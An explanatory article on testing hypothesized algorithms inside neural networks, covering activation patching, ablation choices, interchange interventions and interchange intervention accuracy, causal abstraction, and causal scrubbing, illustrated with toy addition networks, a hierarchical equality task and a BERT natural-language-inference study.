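# Testing hypothesized algorithms in neural networks with causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

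## Finding where a behaviour is computed and testing how it is computed

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies the procedure the network uses, so researchers have to recover it from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides that work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking the hypotheses. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing are two methods for the third step. In both, a researcher overwrites values inside the running network and checks whether the output changes or stays the same, as the hypothesized algorithm implies it should.

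### A network as a graph of computations

A neural network's computation can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow from each result to the results that depend on it. The value at a node for a particular input is called an activation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat this graph as a causal graph, in which changing the value at one node can change the values at nodes downstream. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every small variable in a neural network exactly, which they cannot do when studying the weather, brains or economies.

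*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lays out the regular graph of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary network that works on each token position separately. The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Every head and every MLP takes its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token that might come next.

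Because the components only add to the residual stream, its final value is the sum of their outputs, and an early head can affect a much later MLP without going through the layers in between.

Training reduces the loss, a number that for a language model is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Interpretability researchers also use the loss to test whether disturbing the network's internals disrupts a behaviour. If the loss hardly changes, the behaviour is intact.

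Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph into nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied language models with 234 to 1,188 nodes if each node is a whole head or MLP, and 229,376 to 350,208 if each node is a single MLP neuron. Their findings depended a good deal on this choice.

### Activation patching and what it leaves open

The basic experiment on such a graph is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This prompt is the base input, the one the model is processing. The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs in one respect, "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it and saves the activations. This is the source input, which supplies the replacement. The experimenter then runs the model on the base input again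 but replaces one activation, say the output of the MLP in a middle layer, with the saved value from the source input. The rest of the computation uses the replaced value. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", the replaced activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer shows where that information travels through the model.

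The map depends on the pair of prompts. If the source were the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would locate the parts that track the language of the prompt. The procedure misses parts that respond to neither change, such as any that represent "the answer is a place".

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination. If the experimenter starts from random words and patches in single activations from the "Nobel Peace" run, only the neuron's output restores "Prize", because the copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". If the experimenter starts from "Nobel Peace" and patches in activations from random words, patching the head, the neuron or either word disrupts the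 answer. The first experiment tests which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second tests which are necessary to maintain it. *PatchLens (2026)*, a paper that adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. This inference is too quick, because patching in the head's output alone doesn't restore "Prize" in the toy circuit, even though the head holds half of the relevant information.

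Even if the experimenter does all this correctly and patching one MLP reliably changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the result doesn't show what the MLP computes. Its output might identify the landmark, with a later part of the model looking up the city, or it might already encode the city. The patched model answers "Paris" in both cases. To separate the two hypotheses, the experimenter needs a base input on which they imply different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Patching in the activation from the Louvre prompt should now give "France" if the activation encodes the landmark, but push the output towards "Paris" if it encodes the city. Designing this test requires a hypothesis about the algorithm.

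Li and Subramani's results suggest that a set of components can matter for a task without doing a job specific to that task. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, they identified the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most, called the task's circuit. Zeroing a circuit usually hurt its task more than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up, which is the standard evidence that a circuit is real. But zeroing a different task's circuit hurt about as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly in MLPs that every task needed. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

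In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from an activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)* points out that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in what the network does. Probing can show that a part of the network contains certain information, and patching can show that the network uses that part, but a claim about an algorithm requires showing that the network uses that information.

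### Same outputs, different steps

Comparing a network's outputs with those of a hypothesized algorithm cannot establish that the network uses that algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Mergesort and quicksort are an example. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts the smaller items on one side and the larger on the other, sorts each side, and joins the pieces end to end without further comparisons. Both turn the list 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list as well. They are therefore extensionally equivalent, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs, whatever the intermediate steps.

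Mergesort and quicksort return the same output for any list, but replacing an intermediate value can distinguish them. When mergesort sorts 3, 1, 4, 2, it sorts the left half into 1, 3. On 9, 7, 8, 5, the sorted left half is 7, 9. If we replace 1, 3 with 7, 9 in the first run, mergesort merges 7, 9 with 2, 4 and returns 2, 4, 7, 9, which is still in order. Quicksort doesn't compute a sorted left half. If it uses the first item as its pivot, it computes a sorted list of the items smaller than the pivot, which is 1, 2 for the first input and 5, 7, 8 for the second. Replacing 1, 2 with 5, 7, 8 makes quicksort return 5, 7, 8, 3, 4, which is out of order and one item too long.

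People's intuitions are a poor guide to which algorithm a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found on the same kind of task that small changes to a network's settings or random starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm from the same training data. Good performance on modular addition is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses.

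### What a testable hypothesis contains

A hypothesis like "the model looks up the landmark and then its city" is too vague to test by intervention. A testable version has three parts.

A hypothesized algorithm needs variables, each with a range of possible values, and functions that compute each variable from the ones before it. For a prompt that asks which city or country a landmark is in, the variables could be Landmark (Colosseum, Louvre and so on), Attribute (city or country) and Answer. Landmark and Attribute come from the words of the prompt, and Answer comes from a table indexed by the two. The variables and functions together make a small causal graph, called the high-level model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma (2025)* also defines an algorithm this way, as a deterministic causal model on a graph without loops. With such a model, one can set Landmark to "Louvre" by hand,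 leave the prompt unchanged, and compute what Answer would then be.

The low-level model is the network, seen as a graph. The last thing needed is an alignment, a claim about which part of the network stores which variable. Here it might pair Landmark with the output of a certain MLP at the landmark's last token. Without an alignment, the hypothesis implies nothing about any particular activation, and the researcher doesn't know where to intervene.

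A failed test is therefore evidence against the combination of algorithm and alignment. The researcher may have the right algorithm but have aligned it with the wrong parts of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that testing the wrong alignments can miss causal structure that exists. The opposite risk is that a researcher who tries enough alignments will find one under which a false algorithm passes.

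### Three ways to remove a part's information

An alignment usually covers a small share of the network, and the hypothesis implies that the rest does not matter for the behaviour. To test that half of the claim, researchers ablate: they destroy the information in a part and see whether the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of replacing a part's activation, its indirect effect, as

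IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the activation that the part would naturally have, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter forces on it. In activation patching z₂ comes from a chosen source input. The three common ablations are three other choices of z₂. *Thinking Sparks! (2025)* supplies a decomposition that makes zero and mean ablation easy to compare, and it extends naturally to resampling. Write the part's activation as its average over a dataset plus its deviation on the present input, μ + δ(x).

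| Ablation | Value forced on the part | What later parts still receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from this part |
| Mean | μ | The average, identical on every input |
| Resampling | μ + δ(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the dataset | An ordinary activation that belongs to some other input |

The right kind of ablation depends on what it means to say that a part of the network "does not matter". *Causal Scrubbing*, the post in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced its method, chooses on this basis. Researchers normally mean that the part's activation carries no information about the current input that the behaviour needs, though later parts may rely on the activation having its usual size and spread. Resampling ablation tests that claim and little else, since it keeps the usual range of activations and removes only their link to the current input. If the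 claim were instead that the network never uses the part at all, filling it with enormous numbers should do no harm, and almost no part of a real network would pass that test.

Redwood Research adds three objections to zero and mean ablation. First, they push the network into states it does not normally enter, and do so in an unprincipled way, since the ablated part may never produce zero or its average value. Second, their effect on measured performance is unpredictable. For example, a network that estimates some quantity might happen to give higher estimates whenever an irrelevant part is set to exactly its average. Mean ablation would then raise the estimates, making the part look useful on data where the network already overestimates and harmful on data where it underestimates. Third, both ablations remove variation that the network may depend on.

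The example for the last complaint is a made-up model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Normally the model computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and performs nearly as well. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that M2 is irrelevant and tests this by setting its output to zero, or to its average, which in this example is also zero. This has the same effect on the rest of the model as dropout, so the model switches to M3, performance holds up, and the false belief seems to be confirmed. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with its output on a different input. Because this output looks normal, the model doesn't switch to M3. It uses the wrong value, and performance falls.

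Redwood Research concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but real transformers do have backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that contribute to a task only after an experimenter disables the head that normally performs it. One study estimated that this compensation restores about 0.7 of the lost effect. However, resampling does not handle every kind of redundancy. If two parts always run in parallel and either is enough, resampling one does not change the output, so both look dispensable when tested singly. The experimenter has to replace both at once.

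The choice of replacement makes little difference in some experiments. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models (2026)*, removing the five heads that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, lowered the score by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. But *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. A researcher cannot know in advance whether the choice will matter, and a result that holds under only one kind of replacement deserves suspicion.

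When a network behaves under intervention as a hypothesis predicts, it is unclear exactly what this confirms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes explaining what it means to implement a computation in terms of causal abstraction, the relation that holds when matching interventions on the algorithm and on the network always have matching effects. On that view, a perfect match across every intervention would leave little doubt that the network implements the algorithm. But actual tests sample only some inputs and interventions, usually score below 100%, and follow a search for an alignment between algorithm and network that works. Redwood Research acknowledges that its own test, causal scrubbing, cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and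 Toneva, 2026) finds that the field still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

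## Interchange interventions: swapping internal values and predicting the result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* introduces the method with a small network that adds three digits. We assume the network always gives the right total. A researcher might guess that it adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result, as a person adding by hand probably would. The high-level model for this guess has an intermediate variable S = x₁ + x₂, a variable W that copies x₃, and an output S + W.

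### Predicting the effect of a swap

On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and returns 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and returns 15. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but set S to 9, its value on the source input, W is still 3, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. This is not the correct total for either input.

To test the network, the researcher also needs an alignment, such as the claim that hidden unit 1 stores S. The researcher uses activation patching to replace the activation of unit 1 on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (4, 5, 6). Replacing both the activation and the matching variable of the algorithm is an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is correct, the network will now return 12. The researcher doesn't need to know how unit 1 encodes the number nine, because the activation comes from the source run.

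The appendices of the paper contain two tiny networks that both add three digits perfectly. Each has three hidden units. In network A, unit 1 computes x₁ + x₂, unit 2 copies x₃, unit 3 computes x₁ + x₂ a second time, and the output is unit 1 plus unit 2. In network B, unit 1 computes x₁ + x₂, unit 2 computes the whole sum, unit 3 copies x₃, and the output is simply unit 2. Swapping each unit in turn, with (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, gives these outputs:

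| Unit swapped | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

The algorithm predicts 12 for a swap of S and 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 for a swap of W. Network A matches both predictions if unit 1 stores S and unit 2 stores W. If a researcher had aligned S with unit 3, the swap would have returned 6 instead of 12, which would have ruled out that alignment but not the algorithm. Network B never returns 12, even when several of its units are swapped at once, because its output depends only on unit 2 and so is always 6 or 15. This rules out the algorithm for network B under every alignment that uses whole units. Few real networks can be checked this exhaustively.

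A single agreement is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs is a poor choice. Each digit of the source is 3 more than the matching digit of the base, so a unit that stored x₂ + x₃ or x₁ + x₃ would also produce 12. Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base with the same source. The algorithm then predicts 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, while a unit storing x₂ + x₃ would give 12 and one storing x₁ + x₃ would give 13. The thousand possible inputs form a million ordered pairs of base and source, and agreement on all of them would rule out every alternative of this kind.

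Even full agreement would not show that the network adds x₁ and x₂ at the swapped location. Suppose that location consists of two neurons, one holding x₁ and the other x₂, and the network adds them only at the output. Swapping both neurons together would still always give the predicted answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* concludes from full agreement that the network composes the two digits into their sum at the aligned location. The swaps show only that later steps get the information they use about x₁ + x₂ from this location. Swapping one neuron alone would show that the digits are still separate in this example, since moving over just the 4 would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

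### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The requirement that matching interventions have matching effects comes from general work on causal models, which at first did not concern neural networks. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models with different variables can both accurately describe one system, and named the relation between such models exact transformation. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern studied a narrower relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the coarser model corresponds to its own cluster of variables in the finer one. Scientists have used such theories to analyse weather patterns, epidemics and human brains.

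Geiger, Richardson and Potts brought the experiment to language models in 2020, using an early version on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* connected interchange interventions to Beckers and Halpern's definition. The general theory by Geiger and colleagues, submitted to a journal in January 2023 and published in May 2025, also covers many other interpretability methods, including activation patching, ablation and causal scrubbing.

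Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. An intervention i fixes some of a model's variables. M_i is the model M after the intervention, and Solve(M_i) gives the resulting values of all its variables. An interchange intervention with base b, source s and target variables X fixes the inputs to b and fixes X to the values it has in Solve(M_s).

An alignment has two parts. The first is a division of the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, with a non-empty cell Π_V for each variable V of the algorithm and one more cell for variables that have no counterpart. The second is a function π_V for each V, which translates activations in Π_V into values of V. This function may be undefined for some activations, whereas Beckers and Halpern required it to cover all of them. The looser definition suits neural networks because most possible activation vectors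 never occur at a given layer and don't correspond to any value of the algorithm's variables.

The functions π_V together give a translation τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L under this alignment if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

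for every intervention i that has a translation. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values for all of the algorithm's variables.

In practice nobody knows π_V for a hidden layer in advance, so Geiger and colleagues build it from examples. They run the same input through both models and stipulate that the activation in the cell represents the value of V on that input. This can fail before any swap. In network B, unit 2 holds 6 for both (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 6), but S is 3 for the first and 0 for the second, so unit 2 cannot store S. The construction also interprets only activations that occur on some input, so setting a unit to an arbitrary number generally corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

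An algorithm with several intermediate variables also needs tests that swap in values from several sources at once. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, S taken from (4, 5, 6) and W taken from (0, 7, 8), the algorithm returns 9 + 8 = 17. The definition requires the network to match the algorithm on these combinations too, and testing S and W separately does not guarantee that it will.

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring the variables that have no counterpart, merging each cell into a single variable, and treating many different activations as the same value. The resulting model leaves out how the network carries out a step inside a cell, and it can have only a few arrows even when every unit in the network connects to every unit of the next layer. The 2025 theory also covers variables that a network stores along directions that span many neurons, where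 cells made of whole neurons would overlap. Researchers usually find these directions by training, using distributed alignment search.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and a trained network will rarely match an algorithm on every swap. The usual graded measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger and others proposed in 2022:

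IIA = E_{i∼P} [ 1 if L_i and H_ω(i) give the same output, otherwise 0 ]

Here P is a probability distribution over the interventions that have a translation, and E is the average over P. IIA is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing inside the network, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's outputs.

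Geiger and colleagues illustrate their theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (do the first two shapes match?) and Y₂ (do the last two match?), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. The table below shows six swaps of Y₁ on an imagined network, where A, B and C stand for the three shapes. Geiger and colleagues work through the swap in the first row.

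| Base | Source | Output before the swap | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the swap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A B | B A A A | False | True | True | yes |
| A A B B | C C A B | True | True | True | yes |
| A B C C | B A C C | False | False | False | yes |
| A B A C | C C B B | True | False | True | no |
| B B A C | A A C C | False | False | False | yes |
| A C B B | B B A C | False | True | True | yes |

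The imagined network's output matches the algorithm's prediction on five of the six swaps, an IIA of 83%. But in three of the rows, the source and base have the same value of Y₁, so the algorithm predicts no change in the output. A location with no effect on the output would pass those three rows too. On the three swaps that should change the output, the network matches the prediction on two, while such a location would match on none.

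The IIA of a location with no influence on the output depends on the task. In hierarchical equality, if the experimenter draws each shape uniformly from three, Y₁ is true a third of the time, so base and source share its value with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, and such a location scores about 56%. In the addition task, it would score only 6.7%, the probability that two random inputs have the same x₁ + x₂. An IIA of 60% is therefore barely above the baseline for hierarchical equality but a substantial partial success for addition. A reported IIA is hard to interpret without this baseline or the score on only the swaps that should change the output.

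Swaps that should leave the output unchanged can reveal that a location stores more than the hypothesized variable. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (2, 1, 6) as source, S is 3 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts 6. If the location stored the whole sum, the swap would change the output to 9. Most of the evidence that a location does what the algorithm claims still comes from swaps that change the output.

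IIA is an average, so a rare but systematic failure barely lowers it. An earlier measure of approximate abstraction by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern uses the largest discrepancy instead, so a single bad swap can determine the score. IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas constructive abstraction requires every aligned variable to match.

Geiger and colleagues built one network by hand to satisfy the full definition for hierarchical equality. Four neurons in the first hidden layer represent Y₁ and the other four represent Y₂. The 81 possible inputs give 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source when one variable is swapped, and 81³ = 531,441 when both are swapped from separate sources. They checked by program that the network agrees with the algorithm on every combination. Networks that learn from data are a harder case, and Stanford AI Lab reports that a network can have perfect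 accuracy on its task but an imperfect IIA. Its researchers have also trained networks to agree with a chosen algorithm under swaps.

### The 2021 study of natural language inference

The first substantial application was the case study in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Its dataset consisted of template sentences with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" is paired with "every silly professor sells not every chair" and labeled neutral. The dataset's creators had generated the labels with an algorithm from natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with phrases. The algorithm lines up the two sentences, works out how each pair of matching words is related (for example, whether they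 are equivalent), and combines these relations up a tree until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences. This algorithm was a detailed candidate for what a successful network might be doing.

They trained two networks on 500,000 examples from the hardest train-test split of the data. One was BERT, a transformer already trained on large amounts of English text. The other was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence word by word in both directions, and it started from random weights. BERT labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly and the LSTM 46.3%. The best earlier result was 80.2%, from a model whose architecture copied the tree.

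The researchers tested the tree one intermediate node at a time. For each of 14 nodes, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases, they wrote a reduced algorithm that computes that relation and then works out the label from it and the rest of the input. They then searched for a place in the network that could store the relation. Any activation was a candidate in principle, so they limited the search to vectors in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, at the positions of the words under the node and of two marker tokens that BERT adds to its input. This came to 154 sets of experiments, which took a little over an hour each on average.

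For every candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs as base and source. They called a pair successful if the network and the algorithm gave the same label after the swap, and impactful if the swap changed the algorithm's label. They then looked for the largest subset of the 1,000 examples on which the algorithm is an exact abstraction, rather than computing an average. To find it, they drew a graph with the examples as points and connected two examples if the swaps in both directions succeeded. They searched this graph for the largest group that has every example connected to every other and contains at least one impactful pair.

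For almost all of the nodes, the researchers found such groups covering a significant part of the sample in BERT, but the groups in the LSTM were much smaller. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective that modifies the object in the premise. The researchers concluded that BERT partially realizes the structure of the natural logic algorithm.

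The comparison between the networks is the most persuasive part, because the same search procedure had the same chance to find spurious matches in both. The sizes of the groups are harder to interpret. Each group needs only one impactful pair, which is a lenient requirement, because examples that share the same relation at a node will connect to one another even at a location with no influence on the output. The researchers also picked each group after seeing the results, so there is no way to tell whether a new example would belong to it. Because they tested the nodes one at a time, the results do not show that BERT computes each relation from the ones below it in the tree.

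The researchers trained the networks on each sentence pair and also on the pairs of phrases inside it, labelled with the relations that the algorithm assigns to them. BERT therefore learned to output the same relations that the researchers later looked for inside it. Without the phrase pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The phrase training doesn't undermine the finding that BERT uses these relations when it labels whole sentences, but it makes the study poor evidence that networks arrive at such an algorithm by themselves.

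### Why a successful probe is weaker evidence

The same study trained probes to predict each relation from BERT's activations. The probes for the object noun phrases succeeded at nearly every location the researchers tried, while the swaps identified a small number. This pattern held after the researchers subtracted each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels to discount what the probe could learn by memorizing.

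The two toy networks show how this happens. In network A, a probe would read x₁ + x₂ perfectly from both unit 1 and unit 3, but swapping unit 3 leaves the output at 6. Network B uses neither unit 1 nor unit 3, yet a probe can recover x₁ + x₂ from unit 1 and x₃ from unit 3, which looks like strong support for the algorithm with S and W. An interchange intervention tests whether later layers use the activation as hypothesized, because its prediction goes wrong if they ignore the activation or use it for something else.

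Methods that measure how much a unit influences the output are sensitive to causal effects, but they reduce each unit to one number. The paper gives the example of a network that adds four digits, with one unit for x₁ + x₂ and another for x₃ + x₄. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7, and integrated gradients, a common method of this type, assigns each a contribution of 7. Swapping in activations from (1, 1, 4, 4) one unit at a time distinguishes them, because the output becomes 2 + 7 = 9 for the first unit and 7 + 8 = 15 for the second.

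Probes are still useful for deciding where to run swaps. Stanford AI Lab describes using probes and measures of influence to narrow down the candidate locations in a large model, where testing every possible alignment is infeasible.

### Redundant causes and joint interventions

A swap can also fail at a location that does store the variable. Suppose we change network A so that its output is the larger of units 1 and 3, plus unit 2. Units 1 and 3 both hold x₁ + x₂, so the network still adds correctly. If we take (4, 5, 6) as the base and swap in unit 1 from (1, 2, 3), the algorithm predicts 3 + 6 = 9. But unit 3 still holds 9, so the network returns 9 + 6 = 15, its original output. The opposite swap, from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), gives 12 as predicted. Over random inputs, swapping either unit 1 or unit 3 alone would give an IIA of about 53%.

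*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which such experiments assume. On this theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers have long known that the theory has trouble with cases like two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither counts as a cause. The same problem arises in a network when each of two neurons pushes a later neuron close to its maximum on its own.

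Two components can look redundant on a narrow dataset even if they do different jobs. Mueller imagines a neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the score of country names. On questions that contain both kinds of term, the neurons seem interchangeable. Inputs from other domains, or a different measure of the output, would reveal the difference.

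Interchange interventions can also miss backup components. Like resampling, an interchange intervention on the main component usually leaves the backup inactive, so an algorithm that omits the backup can still pass the test. That algorithm is accurate for the inputs tested, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what happens after the main component is removed.

The definition of an alignment already allows joint interventions on parallel copies, because the cell for a variable can contain any number of units. If S corresponds to units 1 and 3 together, swapping both from (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 6) gives 3 + 6 = 9, and the altered network agrees with the algorithm on every swap. It is hard to know which components to group. Twenty attention heads form over a million possible sets, so Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, though these can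 stall if no single component has any effect on its own. He also recommends intervening in both directions, which would reveal the influence of unit 1 in the altered network, because that unit can raise the output but not lower it.

It is unclear how often exact redundancy occurs. Mueller notes that researchers had not yet shown that large language models contain groups of components that are each sufficient at the same time. More often, the effects of similar components add up, so each has a measurable share. If the altered network averaged units 1 and 3 instead of taking the larger, swapping unit 1 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would return 9, halfway between the original 6 and the predicted 12. IIA counts this as a failure, so a researcher who suspects shared storage should also check how far the output moved.

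## Causal scrubbing: resampling everything a hypothesis says may vary

An interchange intervention usually swaps in an activation that should change the output in a particular way. A hypothesis about a network also implies that many other swaps should change nothing. For example, if a hidden unit stores only x₁ + x₂, a researcher can replace its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (2, 1, 9), because x₁ + x₂ is 3 for both inputs. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, combines every swap that a hypothesis permits in one run and measures how well the network still performs.

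Redwood Research wanted a general check to replace the ad hoc ones then in use. The best-known paper on induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) offered six lines of evidence, and readers had to judge for themselves how strong the combined evidence was. Redwood modeled causal scrubbing on property-based testing in software, where a program generates test cases from a statement of how the code should behave. Causal scrubbing similarly generates its swaps from the hypothesis, and it returns one number for the whole explanation. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, later wrote that he saw no simpler way to get such a number, because getting one requires making all the swaps at once.

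### The three parts of a hypothesis

A researcher first chooses a behaviour to explain, expressed as the average of a function f over a dataset D. Usually f contains the network and its loss function, and every item in the dataset includes the correct label, so the average of f is the network's average loss. The dataset determines what the explanation is about. To study how a model continues repeated phrases, for example, a researcher would use texts in which a phrase starts to repeat.

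A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c). G is the network's graph, including the loss. The researcher decides how to divide G into nodes, but it must give the same value as f on every possible input. I is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes are features a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3". It serves as the high-level model. The correspondence c is the alignment, which assigns a node of G to each node of I.

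The correspondence c must assign a different node of G to each node of I, and if one node of I feeds into another, the matching nodes of G must be connected too. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c matches input to input and output to output. Both graphs take items from the same domain. These conditions mean that c picks out a set of paths through the network with the same shape as I, and the hypothesis implies that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the behaviour.

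In Redwood Research's example, each item (z₁, z₂, z₃, y) consists of three numbers and a label y that is true or false. In G, the nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, D reads A, B and C, and the output node computes the loss from D and y. In the interpretation, the feature A′ is true if z₁ > 3, B′ is true if z₂ > 3, and D′ is true if A′ or B′ is true. The correspondence pairs A′ with A, B′ with B and D′ with D. Nothing in the interpretation corresponds to C.

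Unlike an alignment in the theory of causal abstraction, c has no functions that translate activations into values, so the hypothesis does not specify A's activation when z₁ > 3. Causal scrubbing therefore tests only the weaker claim that A treats all inputs with the same value of A′ alike. The hypothesis that A detects z₁ ≤ 3 would give the same test, because that feature sorts the inputs into the same two groups.

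The interpretation doesn't have to solve the task accurately. If D′ disagrees with the label on some items, the hypothesis implies that the network gets those items wrong.

### Two kinds of permitted replacement

A′ is true for both of the items (5, 6, 7, true) and (8, 0, 4, true), since 5 and 8 are greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second item works as well as its activation on the first, so the researcher can swap it in while the network processes (5, 6, 7). The same goes for D, because D′ is true for both items. But B′ is true for the first item and false for the second, so the hypothesis doesn't permit this swap for B.

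Parts that the interpretation leaves out can take their values from any item. Only z₁ should matter to A, so the z₂ and z₃ that A reads can come from a random item. B can likewise read a random z₁ and z₃, and C can run entirely on a random item. The researcher is often claiming that a connection, rather than a number, is unimportant. Here, z₂ should matter to B but not to A.

Redwood Research thinks of a hypothesis as a blacklist of interventions. In every run, the test makes every replacement it can except those on the blacklist. Ordinary resampling ablation of a single component is a special case in which the hypothesis implies only that this component's output doesn't matter.

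### One run of the algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node in the interpretation, it picks a random item that has the required value of the node's feature, then repeats the procedure for the nodes that feed into that node.

Suppose the reference input, the item for which the run computes a loss, is (5, 6, 7, true). The output node needs a label and an activation for D. The table shows the draws that follow, with items I made up to satisfy the conditions.

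| Activation or value needed | Condition on the item | Item drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | D′ is true, as for (5, 6, 7) | (2, 9, 1, true) |
| C | none | (0, 3, 8, false) |
| A | A′ is false, as for (2, 9, 1) | (1, 7, 5, true) |
| z₂ and z₃, for A only | none | (6, 4, 0, true) |
| B | B′ is true, as for (2, 9, 1) | (0, 5, 9, true) |
| z₁ and z₃, for B only | none | (7, 2, 6, true) |

The algorithm also draws items that match on the raw values it still needs, which are the label, A's z₁ and B's z₂. These draws cannot change anything, because a matching item has the same value.

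A now runs on (1, 4, 0), taking the 1 from (1, 7, 5) and the other two numbers from (6, 4, 0). B runs on (7, 5, 6), and C runs on (0, 3, 8). D combines the three results, and the output node compares D's answer with the reference input's label, "true", which is the only part of the reference input still used.

A′ is true for (5, 6, 7), but the A that D receives comes from an item where A′ is false. The hypothesis allows this change because the algorithm chose A's replacement to match (2, 9, 1), the item it drew for D, and D′ is true for that item because of the 9. If the network really computes an OR at D, it doesn't matter which of the two numbers is large.

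Repeating this for many random reference inputs and averaging the results gives the scrubbed expectation. The researcher compares it with the ordinary average of f and usually reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered. If the hypothesis is accurate, the two averages should be close.

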